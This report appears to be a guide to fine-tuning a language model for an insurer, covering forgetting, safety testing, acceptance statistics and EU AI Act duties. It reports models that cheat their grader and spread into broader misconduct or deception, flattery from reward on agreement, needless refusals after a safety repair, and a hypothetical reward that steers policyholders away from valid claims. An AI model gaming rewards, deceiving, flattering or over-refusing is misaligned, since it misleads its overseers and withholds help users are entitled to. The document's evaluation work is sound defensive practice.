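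Models trained with GRPO learned the new tasks and kept almost all of their earlier abilities. They did as well on the new tasks with supervised fine-tuning only when they lost much more of those abilities. The loss was largest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a marked drop in earlier abilities.

The difference comes from how far each method moves the model. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly in its usual wording 60% of the time, correctly in the insurer's house style 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. Rewarding correct answers removes the wrong ones and keeps the other two in their old proportion, 86% to 14%, which is a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from the starting model. Imitating examples written entirely in the house style also makes every answer correct, but the divergence is 2.3 nats, more than six times as large.

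Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, whichever method they used. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. (They averaged over the starting model's responses, while the usual training penalty averages over the policy's.)

In the digit experiment, the researchers also calculated which correct labels would change the model least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities as well as reinforcement learning did. An insurer that wants to train on example answers could therefore reduce forgetting by having the model write several replies and training it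 on the good ones.

Models trained with GRPO kept their abilities without any KL penalty, and Cho and colleagues used a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 or less, so a strong penalty isn't always needed to limit drift. But the six benchmarks did not measure whether the models still refused harmful requests, so keeping the abilities they measured doesn't guarantee safety.

### What may reconcile the results

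The sharpest contrast is between two reinforcement learning experiments. Training left safety largely intact when the grader rewarded correct mathematics, but caused broad misalignment when the grader rewarded inaccurate advice. The content of the reward probably explains the difference, since the training method was the same.

The amount of drift explains why training on example answers often causes more forgetting than training with rewards. Drift is less useful for predicting emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny's runs lasted only 24 steps of four problems each, but cheating still spread into other misconduct. A short run reduces drift but may not prevent a bad habit from generalising.

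Some of the disagreement also comes from what each study tested. Fine-tuning on correct advice caused no emergent misalignment in OpenAI's experiments, while fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible because a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without offering criminal suggestions of its own. No study has varied the reward, the drift and the data together, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

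The insurer's reward falls between the two extremes. Its check for the right clause resembles a mathematics reward and is unlikely to encourage misconduct. The word limit and the tone reward are riskier, because short or soothing replies can leave out warnings. The greatest risk is a judge that regularly passes false statements.

### Running the same tests before and after

The insurer can find out by giving the same tests to the starting model and the tuned one. Testing only the tuned model would not show which faults training had introduced. The insurer should also use the same system prompt for both, because a different prompt alone can change a model's safety. Qi and colleagues used different system prompts for different datasets, and their models' harmfulness scores differed even before fine-tuning.

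The tests should cover at least four things:

- Harmful requests show whether the model still refuses when it should. Some can come from public collections, and others should concern insurance, such as a request for help staging a burglary.
- Safe requests that sound dangerous show whether it refuses too much. One example is how to cut the power to a flooded room.
- Honesty questions show whether it makes things up. The insurer could ask what clause 9.9 covers when the policy has no such clause, or insist that a colleague has already promised payment.
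- General ability questions test reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, even if the assistant will mostly discuss insurance.

Many of these prompts should have nothing to do with insurance. Emergent misalignment showed up in answers to questions about making money or ruling the world, so testing only with insurance questions would miss it. If the assistant can change claim files, the insurer should also give it simulated tasks in which it could hide a mistake. Some conversations should run for several turns, since an assistant may refuse at first and give in later.

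The insurer should write down its limits before seeing any results, because once its handlers like a model, it will be tempted to excuse a worse result. The next table gives an invented example, with 300 prompts for each of the first three tests and 1,000 for the last.

| Fault | Before | After | Rise (points) | Largest rise allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a harmful request | 2% | 3% | 1 ± 2.0 | 2 | More prompts needed |
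| Refuses a safe request | 3% | 11% | 8 ± 3.6 | 3 | Fail |
| Makes a false statement | 8% | 7% | −1 ± 2.5 | 3 | Pass |
| Gets an ability question wrong | 29% | 30% | 1 ± 1.9 | 3 | Pass |

Each test needs its own limit because an average that looks acceptable can hide a large change on one test. Here the average rise is 2.25 points, but the model now refuses one safe request in nine.

Because both models answer the same prompts, the margin of error depends on how many results changed. It is approximately

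margin = 1.96 × √(number of changed results) / number of prompts

On the harmful requests, suppose six replies changed from safe to harmful and three changed from harmful to safe. The observed rise in harmful replies is then 3 / 300, or 1 point, and the margin from the nine changes is 1.96 × √9 / 300, or 2.0 points. The true rise could be as high as 3 points, which is over the limit, so the insurer can't yet pass the model. With four times as many prompts and the same rates, the margin would be 1.0 point. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a very small test would nearly always produce one.

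The insurer may want to allow no cases of the most serious faults. But even if none appear in 300 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Generating several replies to each prompt helps find rare faults.

It is also necessary to test the model on more than one set of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO on a reward for safe responses. The rate of harmful responses fell from 38.2% to 32.6% on one benchmark and from 43.0% to 34.5% on another, but rose from 8.3% to 32.0% on a third, so testing on either of the first two alone would have shown only an improvement.

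The KL divergence in the training log is easy to check and can warn of forgetting, but it can't replace the tests. With an open-weight model, specialists could also look for internal patterns like the toxic persona, which Wang and colleagues detected before their behavioural tests found a problem. However, the researchers already knew what kind of misconduct to look for, and it is unclear how well the method would find an unfamiliar kind.

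### OpenAI's screening and its blind spots

Some suppliers run safety tests of their own. When a job on OpenAI's fine-tuning service finishes, the company tests the new model in 13 categories:

- advice that breaks OpenAI's policies
- threatening harassment
- hate
- threatening hate
- highly sensitive data
- other sensitive data
- help with illicit acts
- propaganda
- instructions for self-harm
- expressions of intent to self-harm
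- sexual content involving minors
- other sexual content
- violence

If the number of failed responses in any category exceeds that category's preset threshold, OpenAI blocks the model from use and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI also screens checkpoints from paused jobs for safety before the customer can use them.

This helps block a badly damaged model, but it covers only part of what the insurer needs to know. The categories concern harmful content, so they may not include a false promise of payment, an invented clause or a missing gas warning. They also don't cover needless refusals or a loss of reasoning ability. A model that cheated its grader and became more deceptive could pass if its responses contained nothing offensive or illegal.

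A pass threshold also doesn't measure change. In a hypothetical category that allows failures in 5% of responses, a model whose failure rate rose from 1% to 4% would pass despite failing four times as often. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use.

As OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, fewer customers will have this screening. An insurer that trains an open-weight model on its own hardware has only its own tests to block a bad result, because no supplier screens the model.

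### Repairing a model that fails

If the tuned model fails a test, the insurer should first test an earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint passes and is nearly as good at the task, the insurer can use it without further training. Otherwise, the insurer must check whether the grader rewarded the fault. If the grader rewarded short replies that omit gas warnings, for example, the insurer can make the warning a pass-or-fail condition in the reward and train again from a checkpoint where some replies still include it.

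A small amount of clean data can sometimes undo broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, although some other kinds of misconduct had not fully returned to their original levels.

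The same approach worked less well for Gulati and Raval. About 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject lowered their model's misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, still far above the original model's 1.4. The two experiments used different models, data and scores, so the insurer can't assume that a small set of safe examples will be enough to repair its model.

A model that almost always gives an unsafe reply may be hard to repair with GRPO. If only 1% of replies are safe, about 92% of groups of eight contain no safe reply and so give no signal. The insurer would then also need written safe answers, like those that Chen and colleagues used.

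Fixing one fault in a model can cause others. In the same experiments, a method called DirectRefusal reduced one model's harmful responses on a safety benchmark from 54.0% to 0.6%, but raised needless refusals from 0.4% to 50.0%. Ordinary GRPO with a safety reward lowered the same model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 47.5% to 37.9%. After any repair, the insurer should repeat every test, including those the model passed before. It should also add new prompts, because a model repaired on the failed prompts may have learned to handle only those.

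## Accepting the tuned model and settling who is responsible

A checkpoint that passes the safety tests may still be no better for its users than the old model. A higher training reward doesn't prove that it is better, because training optimizes for that reward. The insurer needs an acceptance test in which people compare the two models on questions not used to train the new one or choose the checkpoint.

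### A blind comparison on new questions

The insurer could test the tuned model on 200 questions that policyholders sent in after it had finalized its training data. The 100 validation questions are no longer suitable because the insurer used them to choose a checkpoint, and the highest score is partly due to luck. If five checkpoints were all exactly as good as the starting model and handlers judged 100 pairs for each, the highest-scoring one would still win about 56% of its comparisons on average.

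The old model should have the best prompt the insurer can write for it. Otherwise the insurer may attribute to training a gain that a paragraph of instructions would have produced.

For each question, a handler sees both models' replies, unlabelled and in random order. Handlers may still guess which is which, since the tuned model writes shorter replies, so those who worked on the rubric should not take part. The annotators for *Personalized RewardBench* scored general quality separately from the user's own criteria and had to explain in writing why any response was unsatisfactory. The insurer could do the same by asking which reply is more accurate, which one the handler would send, and what is wrong with the other.

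Policyholders should take part too. The insurer should show each of them one reply and ask what they would do next and whether the insurer has agreed to pay. It can then check those answers against the claim file. This is better than asking policyholders which reply they like, which would repeat the mistake OpenAI made with thumbs-up ratings.

### Reading the result

Suppose handlers choose the new model's reply in 116 of the 200 pairs, or 58%. The 95% interval is

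0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 0.58 ± 0.068

or about 51% to 65%. The new model is probably better, but the true preference for it could be very slight. Halving the margin of error would take 800 pairs.

The formula also assumes that the 200 judgments are independent, but they are not if ten handlers judge 20 pairs each and some of them prefer short replies. A standard correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgments per handler and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With m at 20 and ρ at 0.05, the 200 judgments are equivalent to about 103 independent ones, and the interval widens to 48% to 68%. Because that interval includes 50%, the insurer could not rule out that handlers have no preference. If 40 handlers judged five pairs each, the interval at the same ρ would be 50.5% to 65.5%.

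The new model can win overall and still lose on one kind of question. Suppose 150 of the questions are routine and 50 are complaints. The new model might win 98 of the routine pairs (65%) and 18 of the complaints (36%), again a total of 116. The interval for the complaints is about 23% to 49%, so handlers probably prefer the old model there. The insurer could keep sending complaints to the old model, or to a person.

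Serious faults, such as a promise of payment or a missing gas warning, need a separate count. If 1% of replies had such a fault, the chance of finding none in 300 random replies would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 300 with no faults therefore shows, with about 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 replies a month, a 1% rate would affect 100 policyholders. A single fault in the sample raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 replies without a fault.

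Few insurers will have handlers read 3,000 replies closely. If a rule allows no exceptions, it is more practical to check each reply before sending it, for example by holding any reply that mentions payment until a handler has read it.

### Release, retrain or reject

The insurer should write down its decision rules before the test, as with the limits for side effects. They might look like this:

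| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 50%, with no serious faults | Release to a small share of policyholders |
| Handlers prefer the new model overall, but it has a fault that the grader rewarded | Correct the grader and retrain |
| The interval includes 50% | Collect more pairs, or keep the old model |
| The old model with a good prompt does as well | Reject, since the tuned model costs more to maintain |
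| A serious fault appears and nobody can explain it | Reject until someone can |

After retraining, the insurer needs another 200 new questions, because the first set has now influenced the model.

A release could begin with 5% of questions, while a handler approves every reply and the old model stays ready to take over. This stage can measure things the blind comparison can't, such as how many policyholders write again within two weeks because they misunderstood the first reply.

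### What changes after release

The insurer's requirements will change. If the prompt supplies the text of the relevant clause, the insurer can change the wording without retraining the model. A new rule may be harder to introduce. For example, if the insurer decides to approve emergency repairs up to €500 without an assessment, the tuned model may refuse to mention this even when prompted to, because it has learned not to promise payment. The insurer should try changing the prompt first, and change the rubric and retrain only if that fails.

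The mix of users' questions can change while the model stays the same. In the example above, complaints made up a quarter of the questions. If a bad winter raised that share to half, the new model's overall win rate would fall from 58% to about 51%.

Reading 50 random replies a week is enough to notice a large change. If the rate of serious faults rose to 2%, there would be a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first week's sample and a 95% chance of finding at least one in the first three weeks' samples together.

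Updating a model can also affect other systems that use its output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital in which one system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another. An update makes the scores more accurate, but the alarm system may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed. If the insurer's assistant passes its summaries to a fraud detector, the insurer has to test the two together.

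The supplier will eventually retire the base model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1. Because OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, anyone with a tuned version will probably have to repeat the work with another supplier or return to prompting.

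The provider can also retire the judge model. GPT-4o mini, the judge in several of the earlier experiments, shuts down on the same day as GPT-4.1. A new judge has its own errors and its own scale, so the insurer would have to rerun its planted bad answers before trusting the scores. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on 30 November 2026. The insurer should keep its questions, rubrics, comparisons and results in its own files, since these are the parts it can reuse with any model.

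### Who may define a good response

An acceptance test shows whether a model meets a standard, but somebody has to choose the standard. At the insurer, managers set the reward, handlers or policyholders use the assistant, and policyholders bear the consequences. These groups can want different things, but only the managers have a say in the training.

One argument for letting users set their own standards is that the generic standard averages out disagreements within a small group of raters. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that AI systems should serve people with different values and perspectives, and warn that standard alignment training may reduce the range of views a model expresses.

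"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give answers that vary in the same proportions as a population's. A custom reward is closest to the second, but the perspective is chosen during training, and a policyholder who talks to the finished model can't undo that choice.

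Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) accept much of this argument in *Personalisation within bounds*. They object that technology companies tend to prescribe definitions of subjective values, and call the influence of a few raters a "tyranny of the crowdworker". But they list risks of personalisation, including over-reliance on the model, reinforcement of a person's biases, political polarisation and malicious use.

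Flattery is the clearest example of the risk to the user. Someone who rewards agreement will get a model that agrees, as ChatGPT's users found in April 2025. A person may prefer such a model and still make worse decisions with it. A reward built from someone's political choices could also entrench their views, because the model would learn to supply the arguments they already like.

Someone who thinks users should set their own standards can reply that people are free to read only one newspaper, and that a developer who overrides their choice imposes its own taste. This argument is persuasive when the person who sets the standard also bears the result. If a handler wants blunt comments on a draft, nobody else has much reason to object.

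The argument is much less persuasive when the harm falls on someone else. Suppose the insurer rewarded replies after which policyholders dropped their claims. The reward would rise and managers would be pleased. But the replies could discourage people with valid claims while following every rule about length, clauses and promises. Handlers might prefer these replies because they reduce the workload. The tests so far might all miss the problem, because they measure what the insurer wants.

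The insurer could test for this by taking 100 past claims that it paid, giving the policyholders' original questions to both models, and asking people outside the company whether they would claim after reading each reply. If fewer would claim after reading the new model's replies, the reward has benefited the insurer at its customers' expense. Someone outside the team that built the reward should have the authority to stop the release on that evidence.

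Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of control. Law sets the outer limits, organisations add restrictions, and individuals choose freely within both. This arrangement doesn't settle where each limit belongs, but it sensibly requires justification for preferences that affect other people and not for those about style.

### The limits that developers set

The companies that train the base models publish their own restrictions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. A business can change many defaults, such as tone and length, but neither the business nor its users can override the highest-ranked rules. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows businesses to restrict and adjust Claude's behaviour, but not to turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should direct users to emergency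 services when life is at risk, whatever a business instructs.

Both documents mainly cover instructions given to a finished model. Further training can weaken the behaviour they describe, so OpenAI screens tuned models before customers can use them.

The licence is the main limit on how the insurer can use an open-weight model. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which allows modification and commercial use and contains no rules about a tuned model's replies. Other developers attach conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept that an open-source licence may include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. But such restrictions are hard to enforce because a developer can't see what happens on the insurer's own hardware.

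### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. These duties include writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider, so the European Commission gave its interpretation in the guidelines.

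Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the potential of the most advanced models to cause large-scale harm). As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

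The insurer's training run would be far below either threshold. Suppose the insurer trains a 9-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with 64 questions per step and 16 replies per question, and each reply takes 1,000 tokens including the prompt. That makes about 100 million tokens. By a common estimate, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so the run needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower threshold is about 4,500 times as large. Adding the judge model's computation would still leave the total far below that threshold.

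In its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those who do have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on the additional duties for such models and has to notify the Commission.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, point out that some modifications that take little computation can substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks. The experiments on emergent misalignment support this, since 6,000 examples of bad advice were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects. A report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research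 body, considers measuring the change in behaviour directly, but describes how hard it is to decide how much change makes a new model.

Under the guidelines, the one-third compute threshold is only an indication. The actual test is whether the modification changes the model significantly, so a small fine-tuning run could in principle make someone a provider. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

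Below the threshold, the law firm Orrick concludes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), responsibility seems to remain with the original provider, even though the provider did not make the change. Orrick sees an exception when the modified model goes on the market under the modifier's own name or trademark. Endal and colleagues describe a company that sold chatbots built on GPT-4 under a new name and concluded that it was not a model provider, but it had changed only the prompts and the documents the model could consult. An insurer that changes the weights and gives the assistant its own brand falls between these cases and should take legal advice.

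Where the training takes place may also matter. When a customer tunes a model through a supplier's service, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model. An insurer that trains an open-weight model on its own hardware clearly controls the weights. Even if the insurer only uses the model internally, the Commission counts this as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others.

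### Duties that depend on how the insurer uses the model

The AI Act has separate rules for complete AI systems, and these depend more on a system's purpose than on its training. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online text of the law as amended in July 2026, lists three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system: putting one's name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

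An assistant that explains home insurance clauses probably isn't high-risk, but the Act lists assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life or health insurance as a high-risk use. If the insurer used its assistant for this, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system, even without further training. The original provider would then have to share documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system.

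Maintenance is more complicated for a high-risk system, because a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment, the formal check before release. Schnurr considers a system that ranks job applicants. Its owner might retrain it on the latest year's applications or adjust the scoring weights, and its supplier might replace the underlying model. Whether such a change counts as substantial depends largely on whether it was foreseen in the original assessment, and the Commission was still preparing guidance in June 2026. An organisation with such a system should therefore describe its planned retraining in the first assessment.

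These duties now start later. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm lists no change to the test for people who modify general-purpose models. Most transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so the insurer must already make sure policyholders know they are talking to an AI system.

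Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since the same date, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

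Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach in which a company documents every modification, even if it is probably not a provider. This would take the insurer little extra effort, because it needs the same records to repeat the work on a new base model. The file should list the base model and its licence, the rubric and the comparisons, the computation used, the acceptance test results, and who approved the release.
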